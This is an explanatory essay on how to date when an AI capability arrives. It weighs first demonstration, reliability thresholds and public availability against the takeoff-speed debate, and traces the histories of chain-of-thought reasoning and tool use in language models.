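# When an AI capability counts as present: first demonstration, reliability threshold or public availability

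## What does it mean to date an AI capability, and why does the date matter?

An AI capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do, such as translating a page or solving an arithmetic problem. Dating a capability means naming the day from which systems could do the task. Researchers, forecasters and companies often do this, and their dates for the same capability can differ by years even when they agree on the facts, because they mean different things by "could do".

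GPT-3, a text-generating program that OpenAI released in 2020, is a small example. It mostly got multi-step arithmetic problems wrong when users asked for the answer outright. Some users then found that it could solve problems it otherwise got wrong if they had it write out the working first. OpenAI had not changed the program in the meantime. Did GPT-3 gain multi-step arithmetic when OpenAI finished building it, when a user first got a correct solution from it, or only once people knew how to get correct solutions regularly?

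### What a language model consists of

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, one word or part of a word at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training. The model works by continuing the text a user supplies, called the prompt, so a change of wording can lead to a quite different continuation. A prompt that ends with "the answer is" tends to produce a number immediately, while a prompt that contains a worked example tends to produce more working. This is how GPT-3 could fail a problem and solve it in the same week with the same weights. Researchers use the word "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show what it can do.

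Most products also choose among the likely continuations with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Researchers therefore prefer to measure a model's success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, rather than rely on a single striking answer.

A model that has just finished its main training on text is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually then post-train it, using examples of good answers or rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve. Post-training changes the weights, and the finished model may do unasked what the base model did only with a clever prompt. Developers may also build a harness, which is software around the model that gives it a calculator or a search engine, stores its notes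 and lets it try again after a failure, all without changing its weights. So when a system does better this year than last, the cause may be new weights, a better prompt or a better harness, and anyone dating the improvement has to decide which of these count as part of "the system".

### Five rules for fixing the date

People who date capabilities mostly rely on one of five rules, often without stating which.

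| Rule | The capability is present from the day on which |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | someone records the earliest success, in a paper, a post or a game log |
| Reliability threshold | a system reaches a stated success rate on a defined set of tasks |
| Use inside the developer | the developer's own staff begin to use the capability in their work |
| Public availability | people outside the developer can use the capability, free or paid |
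| Default behaviour | a product does the task for an ordinary user who gives no special instruction |

GPT-3's arithmetic is an exception to the order of dates in the table, because outsiders already had access to the model when some of them found out how to make it work through a problem. The public availability rule, as it stands, does not settle whether people can "use" a capability that nobody has yet discovered.

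The gaps between the dates can be long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, predicted a wide gap between use inside a developer and use by the public. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the pace of AI progress, he said that research prototypes would be much more advanced than anything companies could sell at the time. A capability can also reach some members of the public later than others. For some time, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could get lengthy reasoning only by selecting a special model, such as o3. According to the essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, this lasted until the company released GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Users who had never selected such a model first got the capability with GPT-5, though others had already been using it.

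### The missing-piece argument

Forecasters need these dates to score their predictions, and companies need them to decide when a safety rule applies. The dates also bear on a long dispute over whether AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, through steady progress or in a jump. One reason some people expect a jump is the missing-piece argument, which is that AI will improve abruptly when its builders add one last ingredient.

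Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard takeoff*, drew the idea from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, by his figure, yet human intelligence broke with everything before it. To him this lightly suggested "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The two lines separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, so humans might owe their abilities to a cascade of changes rather than a single one. On the other hand, the gross anatomy of the two brains has not diverged much, and human artefacts became more sophisticated quite suddenly, a few tens of thousands of years ago. He also admitted that the image cannot be literally true of evolution. A machine lacks a gear when somebody has designed it around that gear and then removed it, and evolution does not build animals that way. He added that none of this necessarily applies to systems that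 human programmers build.

Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky argued more firmly that natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes (Yudkowsky and Christiano). If humans nonetheless became competent in so many fields at once, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee must produce all of those abilities. Brains that evolution had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans proved general enough to build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small design change can sometimes greatly expand what a mind can do, and that AI researchers might come upon such a change.

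The term "missing gear" is used for several different claims. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence*, which is more a set of working notes than a finished analysis, tries to distinguish them. A "secret sauce" is a large, final conceptual breakthrough. A missing gear is a small final part with a disproportionately large effect. With a payoff threshold, the final part need not be special. The system improves steadily until it becomes good enough to be useful, as when an AI that was no help in AI research becomes just good enough to take over one portion of it. These claims call for different kinds of date. A breakthrough first works on a particular day, so the first demonstration seems to be the date to look for. A payoff threshold shows up only in how well a system performs, so a record of first successes may not reveal when it was crossed.

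AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI may develop, compiled a fuller list of arguments for sudden progress. Grace (2018) explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that she started the list because the debate had changed so few minds. The closest to the missing-piece argument is the one labeled "one algorithm" in the project's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The argument is that people may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring great progress by some measure. Intelligence may be simple in this sense, since evolution found it relatively quickly.

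The argument depends on whether researchers have already found the algorithm. If they haven't, progress should jump when somebody does. If they have, in the form of present-day deep learning, what remains is mostly to gather enough computing power, and one would ordinarily expect that to go smoothly.

AI Impacts found the case weak. Society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. The project had verified about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. It recorded one reason AI could be an exception, though it said it did not understand the basis for it well. The forerunners of AGI may be useless, as half a word processor is, so that steady work produces nothing noticeable until the end.

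### The reply: a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, published the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), on the same day as Grace's post. He argued that before people build an incredibly intelligent AI, they will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. He put this in testable form by predicting that world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

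His shorter *Arguments about fast takeoff* reduces the case to two premises: "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact". He thought this reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considered the comparison with chimpanzees his opponents' best argument but still found it weak. He argued that a modest change could enormously improve chimpanzees' ability to do science because evolution was not selecting for it, whereas engineers will be working on usefulness from the start.

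The same reasoning gives us reason to expect any important ingredient to appear early and in poor condition. If a property matters a great deal, such as the ability to go on learning without limit, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first version will appear well before a good version is possible. AI Impacts compares this to a hypothetical case in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would do so as soon as they could. Bullet speed might jump, but the value buyers got for their money would not. AI Impacts notes that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it.

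In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky answered that the first premise is nearly always true and proves little. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not working aeroplanes that were just 80% slower. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, consisted mostly of standard techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any sudden jump, somebody would look back and point out earlier systems that had foreshadowed it.

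The dispute continued in a later round of the discussion (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues). Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, had summed up Christiano's view by saying that things do happen for a first time, but as poor prototypes such as the Wright Flyer, and that they make a big impact only after much investment, as commercial aircraft did decades later. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, agreed that the first AGI systems would be poor compared with later ones. But he objected that Christiano's argument requires them to be unimpressive compared with the AI that came just before, and he could see no physical law that would make every first instance of a technology feeble. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, answered that if new discoveries in other fields very rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a reason, known or not, and we should expect it to apply to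 AI until some particular fact about AI suggests otherwise.

### Why both sides need a date

Neither side can use the history of AI as evidence without first deciding when each ingredient arrived. One example is the habit of working through a problem in steps. If we date it late, by a high reliability threshold or by default behaviour, AI seems to have lacked it until some recent year and to have improved soon afterwards at many tasks together, as one would expect from the missing-piece argument. If we date it early, by the first recorded success, it seems to have existed for years while little changed, and the later gains seem to come from ordinary work on something everybody already had.

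The early date supports Christiano's premise that a cruder version comes first. But if the crude version was of hardly any use, the date fits less well with his other premise, that a slightly worse version has almost as large an effect. He can answer that a first demonstration is usually far cruder than "slightly worse", and that the relevant forerunner is some intermediate version, which would then need its own date. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique by Richard Ngo, another participant in the 2021 discussions, raises a similar question about animals. Other species might lack the beginnings of culture because evolution happened to neglect them, or because such beginnings bring little benefit until a creature is close to human in other respects. If the second explanation is right, an ingredient could be present in a weak form for a long time and still produce a jump.

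Each side can also suspect the other of choosing a date that suits its argument. Someone can nearly always find an early forerunner, as Yudkowsky said. Someone can just as easily wait until a product impresses the public and call that the arrival. A rule that treats a capability as wholly absent until a certain day and wholly present afterward will make any history look abrupt. AI Impacts, which measures jumps in years of earlier progress, leaves such cases out of its count because every quantity goes from zero to something once, including the number of scooters of a given brand.

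The same difficulty affects claims about what AI lacks now. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* says that current systems are missing something and suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, but concedes that all of them are debatable, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory. If that form of memory counts, the missing piece must be something else, if there is one. Anyone who thinks memory is still missing has to specify how much better ChatGPT's would need to be, how often it would need to work, and for whom.

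## When did chain-of-thought reasoning arrive?

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its final answer. Its arrival is usually dated to 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) begins its history that year, with a prompting trick that researchers found partly by accident and partly by design. *Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020. Gwern, who experimented with GPT-3 early on, says academics in 2022 rediscovered what hobbyists already knew. Some dates well before 2020 and well after 2022 are also reasonable.

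| Date | What happened | Model | Rule that the date satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Researchers train a model to write out solutions to algebra problems | A small network built for the task | First demonstration, in a specialised system |
| July 2020 | Players of a text game get a model to work through arithmetic in dialogue | GPT-3 | First demonstration in a general language model, and public availability for those who knew the trick |
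| November 2021 | Researchers train language models to use a "scratchpad" | Google models of up to 137 billion weights | Measured improvement, at a modest success rate |
| January 2022 | Researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt | LaMDA and GPT-3, later PaLM | Reliability threshold, if about half is enough |
| May 2022 | Researchers add one sentence to the prompt | A later version of GPT-3, and PaLM | Public availability, with a simple published recipe |
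| From November 2022 | A chat product writes out steps unasked | ChatGPT | Default behaviour, on simple problems |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a model trained to reason at length | o1 | Public availability of long reasoning, for paying users |
| August 2025 | A product decides by itself when to reason at length | GPT-5 | Default behaviour, on hard problems |

The table has no row for internal use by developers, because laboratories seldom publish when their staff began to rely on a capability.

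### Models that learned to write out solutions

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution. They trained a network to write the explanation and then pick one of five options. It chose correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An ordinary network trained on the same explanations did hardly better than guessing. To do better, the researchers had to add a component that inferred a small hidden program behind each explanation.

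This publication includes a measured result, so it meets the first-demonstration rule more clearly than most of the later candidates. It is a weak arrival date because the system did only one thing, and did it badly. But it shows that the idea of having a machine write its working before its answer is older than the large language models that made the idea famous.

### A text game in July 2020

AI Dungeon is an adventure game in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, paying subscribers could switch to a mode called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. One user put the price at about $5 a month.

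OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had reported that the model had trouble with arithmetic. According to Gwern, players of the game and early users of OpenAI's API (a service through which programmers send text to a model from their own software) were the first to overcome this, that summer, by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character solved the problem one step at a time. Gwern says that enthusiasts discussed this widely and that he highlighted it on his page about GPT-3 as something GPT-2 and earlier models could not do. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of tips for users, repeats his recommendation to turn a task into a multi-step process such as a dialogue.

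The episode reached a general readership in April 2026, when Alex Reisner wrote about it in The Atlantic. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists the article as *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. His *April 2026 News* (2026) describes its subject as the discovery of inner monologues on two internet forums, 4chan and LessWrong.

One example of the evidence from 2020 is the LessWrong post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, in which Zachary Robertson described how he used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. He first asked the model how to do this and kept questioning it until it produced something workable. He then used two copies of the game side by side, one to split the first number off the list and the other to add that number to a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, which is correct.

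The model made many mistakes along the way. At one point it gave 0 plus 4 as 5, then corrected the answer after Robertson pointed out the error. Asked for 455 plus 38, it gave 483 instead of 493 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. It then added 278 and 56 correctly, as well as 245 and 76, but gave 1241 instead of 138 as the sum of 115 and 23. The successful run on the four-number list needed two "re-rolls", in each of which Robertson discarded a useless reply and had the model generate another.

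Readers had trouble repeating it. One pasted in the opening question, got an incoherent reply and reported similar disappointments with other people's celebrated GPT-3 examples. Another suspected that the game ran a weaker version of the model than the API. A third said he supplied about four examples, asked a new question, regenerated the answer until he got a good one, and then repeated the process about three times. This probably improves later answers, but it also means that nobody can tell from a transcript how often the model fails. Robertson replied that the first bad response was no reason to give up, and that "It's not 'it works' or 'it doesn't work'."

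He also did much of the work himself, dividing the task, writing the pattern for each half and moving the totals from one copy to the other. One commenter expected the examples that spread furthest to be those in which this human contribution was hardest to see. The fictional dialogues that Gwern describes are better evidence on this point, because the model wrote the successive steps within one text. Nobody seems to have counted attempts and successes for either kind of example.

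### Why writing the steps helps

A language model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. If it has to answer a long multiplication immediately, the whole calculation must fit into that fixed amount. Gwern, quoted in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, says a problem can be too sequential for GPT-3 to have enough "thinking time", even when it could solve every part separately. Writing down the steps gets around this because each partial result becomes part of the text the model reads when it predicts the next word.

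The benefit is large because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a problem takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the answer, the whole solution is right with probability *pⁿ*. With five steps, this is about 59% if each step is 90% reliable and about 95% if each is 99% reliable. With eight steps, the figures are about 43% and 92%.

Writing steps out raises *p*, because each step becomes a small, explicit task of the sort the model is good at. Errors still multiply across steps, so a modest gain per step becomes a big gain in final answers. Gwern estimates that getting from 60% to 95% by enlarging the model, while still asking for the answer outright, might take more than ten times the scale. The same formula may explain why small models gain little from the technique. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will finish a five-step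 problem correctly about 8% of the time, even if it writes out every step.

The formula is a simplification because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Recent models often recheck their work.

Gwern guesses that GPT-3 did not write out steps by default, even though doing so helps a lot, because people rarely write this way. Most of the text a language model learns from gives conclusions without the working, so a model that imitates it will try to answer immediately unless the prompt steers it elsewhere.

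### The papers of 2021 and 2022

Gwern says that several groups rediscovered the technique after 2020, including EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. The first academic paper usually mentioned is *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, which appeared in November 2021. They trained Google language models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while doing long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what a computer program would do. On the polynomials, a model trained to answer directly was right about 32% of the time, and one trained to use the scratchpad about 51%. When they only showed the model a few examples in the prompt, without further training, the figures were about 9% and 20%, still a poor success rate. This second comparison is a controlled version of what the game's players had been doing.

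A month earlier, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), they trained GPT-3 to write out full solutions and a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempts. Together the two models solved about 55% of the test problems.

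Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without the extra training. They put eight solved problems in the prompt before the new question, and compared examples that gave only a question and final answer with examples that also included a few sentences of working. Adding the working raised the share of GSM8K problems solved by Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from about 18% to about 57%. A later version of GPT-3 improved from about 16% to 47%.

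PaLM's 57% was barely above what OpenAI had achieved with its verifier. The paper became famous because eight examples had replaced a training set of thousands. If every problem had exactly five steps, the formula above would put the success rate per step at about 71% before and 89% after, a much smaller change than the one in the headline figure.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps was responsible for the improvement. Accuracy stayed about the same as without any working when the model wrote a row of dots instead, or gave the working after the answer. Worked examples written independently by three people all helped. Only models of roughly 100 billion weights benefited much. Smaller ones produced fluent but illogical steps, and often scored worse than they had without them. The researchers read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, an earlier Google model, and judged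 that nearly half were almost right, with a slip in calculation or a single missing step. This is consistent with single errors spoiling otherwise good chains.

The paper's first version came out in January 2022, but Google did not announce PaLM until April, so PaLM's much-quoted 57% comes from a later revision. Outsiders could not use PaLM at the time, but they could repeat the GPT-3 experiments because OpenAI had dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021.

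In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer from the model's response. With the same later version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of fairly easy word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

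From then on, anyone with an account could get step-by-step solutions by copying five words from a paper. This was a stronger form of public availability than AI Dungeon's, whose users had access to the model but mostly didn't know what to type. On GSM8K, though, the five words produced less accurate answers than worked examples did.

Later models have surpassed these scores. OpenAI reported 92% on GSM8K for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the best models passed 95% in 2024. By then, mistakes in the test's answer key accounted for part of the remaining errors. Developers have moved on to harder problems. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's general-purpose models solved a well-known open problem in mathematics.

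### When the steps became automatic

According to Gwern, training on text that contains worked-out reasoning was standard by 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, already showed the effect of such training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* that asking it to think step by step no longer helped with arithmetic problems, because it usually wrote out the steps without being asked. The instruction still made a difference on some other kinds of reasoning.

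Chain-of-thought reasoning therefore became default behaviour unevenly, task by task, and no announcement marks the date. It also kept growing. Gwern's directory includes a 2025 analysis by Maini of why models not sold as reasoning models had begun "thinking out loud", with measurements of OpenAI's models from June 2023 to August 2025. For short, easy chains of thought, late 2022 is about right as the default-behaviour date, because an ordinary user who typed a school mathematics problem into ChatGPT then would often have seen the working.

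OpenAI's o1 was a larger change. Quanta Magazine treats it as the first of the "large reasoning models", which developers train to write long passages of reasoning and then use them. OpenAI released a preview version to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024. It reported that the full o1, which users did not get until December, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its previous flagship, GPT-4o.

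It is harder to say whether this is a new capability or an improvement in an old one. The output, at least, has the same form as before. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, complains that the industry has made reasoning traces sound exotic when they are just text that the model has learned to write before its answer. Anyone can check this on open-weight models, which are available to download and run, but it is harder to check for o1 and its commercial successors. OpenAI has never shown the public its models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. These models' scores are therefore much better documented than their reasoning.

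A chain of thought from 2022 was usually a few sentences long, and an early mistake tended to stay in it. Reasoning models write far more, try several approaches and abandon some of them. If "chain-of-thought reasoning" means the second kind, the techniques of 2022 were only forerunners, and September 2024 is the natural date.

Even then, most users never picked a reasoning model from ChatGPT's menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI removed the need to choose by adding a switch to ChatGPT that determines whether each request needs lengthy reasoning. OpenAI announced a model with "thinking built in" that was "available to everyone". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the switch had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much duller. Under a strict default-behaviour rule, long reasoning arrived in the most widely used chatbot in August 2025.

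### Do the written steps do the reasoning?

So far I have taken it that the steps contribute something through what they mean, and some researchers doubt this.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the technique certainly improves results, but that the text need not reflect what goes on inside the model. She added that you can delete a lot of it. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by several open models barely affected their answers to math questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss in performance on a formal reasoning task.

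A 2024 study from New York University got strings of dots to work in place of readable steps by training models to use them. Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from dots, but they prompted a finished model that had not been trained to use them.

These results are evidence against the simple view that errors multiply. If a wrong step always ruined the answer, a model trained on wrong steps should do badly. Kambhampati proposes that the extra text works more like muttering to jog one's memory, making a good answer easier to retrieve whatever the words mean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told the magazine that one prominent negative result, from researchers at Apple, was due to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

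The disagreement matters for dating because it concerns what arrived. Both camps accept that models answer more accurately when they write out steps first, and that gain can be dated. That the models reason *by means of* those steps is a further claim. Someone who sides with Kambhampati could accept every row of the table and still hold that chain-of-thought reasoning, taken literally, has no arrival date yet.

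### 2020 or 2022?

If the gain in accuracy is what we are dating, the real contest is between the game players and the academics.

The case for 2020 is that GPT-3 was already producing correct step-by-step solutions to problems it otherwise failed, and players were getting it to do so through a product on sale to the public and telling one another how. Wei and colleagues added nothing to the model that the players lacked. A date of January 2022 would also imply that the players had not seen the capability, when they plainly had.

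The evidence from 2020, however, is anecdotal. The players chose which transcripts to post, regenerated bad replies and supplied hints, and some people who tried to reproduce their results failed. Most of what they showed was arithmetic. Gwern, who wrote the fullest account, promoted the technique at the time, so he is not a neutral source. Later experiments confirmed that the effect was real, but in July 2020 a careful outsider would have had trouble telling how large it was or whether it extended beyond arithmetic.

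Researchers settled those questions in 2022 by comparing the same model with and without the reasoning steps on fixed sets of problems, which covered arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbolic puzzles. They published the prompts, so anyone could repeat the work, and very many people did. The results did not show reliability in the everyday sense, since PaLM still got more than four in ten of the school maths problems in GSM8K wrong. If the threshold is half of GSM8K, OpenAI's verifier system had already crossed it in October 2021, while a threshold of 90% moves the date to GPT-4 in March 2023. January 2022 is when researchers had measured the effect properly, so the date reflects what they knew as much as what the models could do.

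The choice of date also affects a safety argument. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the one by Wei and colleagues. He concludes that the world took a year and a half to learn that a publicly released model was much more capable than anyone had thought, and that evaluating models before release may therefore never be fully reliable. With the 2020 date, the delay shrinks to a couple of months, and the lesson is partly that researchers were not reading the right forums. His main point still holds, because even the players discovered the capability after the release. The GPT-3 in the 2022 experiments was also a later version with additional training, so its scores don't directly measure what the 2020 model could do.

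July 2020 is the better answer if the question is whether a general-purpose language model could do chain-of-thought reasoning at all. People could not count on an improvement, or know roughly how big it would be, until 2022. Neither date fits someone who cares about what ordinary users get.

The earliest defensible date is 2017, for the algebra system, and the latest is August 2025, for ChatGPT's automatic switch, a range of about eight years. Excluding the algebra system because it was never a general language model still leaves a range of five years, from July 2020 to August 2025.

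## When did tool use arrive?

By May 2022, anyone with an OpenAI account could get step-by-step solutions by copying five words into a prompt. Tool use, in which a model calls an outside program such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, requires more than a prompt. A model may write a good request for tomorrow's weather, but nothing happens until other software reads the request and acts on it. OpenAI acknowledged this in a passage that CMSWire (2023) quoted: "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text."

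### How a tool call works

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot where order 4471 is. The shop's software sends the model the question and a description of each function the model may use, with its name, purpose and inputs. The model writes a short structured request containing the name of the order-lookup function and the number 4471, then stops. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before predicting what comes next. The model then either answers the customer or writes another request.

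When OpenAI announced its version of this loop, Simon Willison (2023) described it in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*. The model returns a block of JSON, a standard format for structured data. The programmer's own code then runs the function and passes the result back, so the model never accesses the database directly.

A date for tool use therefore depends on a model that writes valid requests at the right moments, a harness that runs them, and a tool that accepts requests from software, which arrived at different times. Calculators are decades old, and Microsoft's Bing search engine accepted queries from other programs before any language model could make much use of it. Expedia connected to ChatGPT only in 2023.

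A patient person can do the harness's job by hand. Zachary Robertson did roughly this in 2020, when he carried running totals between two copies of AI Dungeon.

### Training a model to use one tool

The date of the first demonstration depends on how general the system has to be. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) mentions SimpleTOD, a 2020 dialogue system whose developers trained a language model to make decisions about API calls (requests to other programs). *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites Cobbe and colleagues' October 2021 work on school mathematics as an example of calculator use.

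The first strong result with a large general model is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), which gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received a summary of the question and the current page, and had to reply with one of ten commands, such as searching Bing, following a link or saving a passage as a reference. OpenAI collected about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser and trained the model on nearly all of them. It also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used around 16,000 of these comparisons to train a second model to score answers.

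In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the people who had recorded the demonstrations. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and the second model picked one, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a single attempt would do. Nakano and colleagues thought the training was essential because a model that had learned only from ordinary text would not know the format of the commands and so could not use the browser.

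In *MRKL Systems* (May 2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues described a design from AI21 Labs in which a "router" sends each question to a suitable program. They tested whether a model could extract the numbers and operation from a sentence and pass them to a calculator. With only a few examples in the prompt, its performance was "far from perfect". After light training on single-digit sums, it got additions of up to nine digits right essentially every time. GPT-3, without a calculator, got about 26% of four-digit additions right.

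This was reliable tool use more than a year before OpenAI offered function calling, but only for simple arithmetic. Even then, a model trained on numerals got only about 16% of questions right when they spelled the numbers out in words. AI21 Labs had a public demonstration and a few partners trying the system.

TALM, by Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, appeared the same month. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), they trained Google's T5 model on tasks that needed a tool, added the tasks it completed to the training set, and repeated the process.

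### Using tools from a prompt

ReAct, from October 2022, showed that a model could sometimes use a tool without any such training. Yao, Zhao and colleagues left the weights of Google's PaLM unchanged and put a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In each example, a written thought led to an action, which led to an observation, the outside program's output. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia article, look for a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

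Access to Wikipedia improved the model's score on one test and slightly lowered it on another. On Fever, which tests checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought alone 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain of thought 29.4%. In a sample of HotpotQA failures, the researchers attributed 23% of ReAct's to useless search results and 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in a loop. Invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Combining the two methods beat either one alone.

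ReAct did better in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. It completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts and averaged 57% across all six. The best prompt with actions but no written thoughts reached 45%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes such results to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the new task. In its experiments, changes as small as a synonym could worsen the model's performance. If this explanation is right, ReAct is weaker evidence that PaLM could use tools in general, though PaLM was certainly using one.

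The ReAct loop is still in use. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares agents that work through a computer's command line, using a plain ReAct loop as the common harness alongside the companies' own products.

Toolformer, from Meta in February 2023, taught a model when to call a tool without recordings of people doing it. Schick and colleagues started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion weights. They had it insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary text, then ran the calls. They kept a call only if seeing it and its result reduced the model's error in predicting the following words by more than a set threshold, compared with seeing no call or seeing the call without its result, whichever gave the lower error. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls included.

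To isolate the effect of the tools, they tested the finished model with its calls switched off and on.

| Set of word problems | Calls off | Calls on | GPT-3, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| SVAMP | 6.3% | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| MAWPS | 15.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |

The first two columns come from the same weights, so anyone dating this model's calculator use has to say whether the calculator was connected.

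Even the model's choice of when to call a tool depended partly on the software running it. Such software normally picks the most likely next word, but Toolformer's started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely. On one set of questions, this raised the share of questions with a call from 8.5% to 100%, and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. The software also allowed only one call per question, and the model's training data had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input.

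### Tools that the public could use

Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, the month of the Toolformer paper. The chatbot searched the web without users having to ask it to, so by the default-behaviour rule web search had arrived by then, at least for the people Microsoft admitted from a waiting list.

On 23 March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced "initial support" for outside services in ChatGPT and a gradual release. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the release began with a small set of users and twelve outside plugins, including Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. OpenAI also added its own web browser and code interpreter.

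Few people seem to have wanted most ChatGPT plugins. In June, Willison (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* that Sam Altman had said plugins had not yet found "product market fit", meaning a body of customers who really wanted them. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day himself, but had not kept using any of the outside plugins. A strict public availability rule would still count all of them as present from the day people could switch them on.

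OpenAI announced function calling on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Programmers could describe their own functions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and get back structured requests to call them, as in the shop example. Before that, they had to prompt a model to use a particular format and hope that it did. Willison recognised the ReAct pattern in the new feature.

Each application still needed its own connector to each service, so ten applications and twenty services could require 200 connectors. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for these connections. If all thirty support it, they need thirty implementations instead of 200 connectors. OpenAI, a competitor, said in March 2025 that it would support the protocol too. MCP greatly increased the number of things a model could act on without giving any model a new ability.

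Reasoning models then began to call tools while still reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which reached paying ChatGPT users in April 2025, could search the web or run a program partway through a chain of thought and use the result as it continued.

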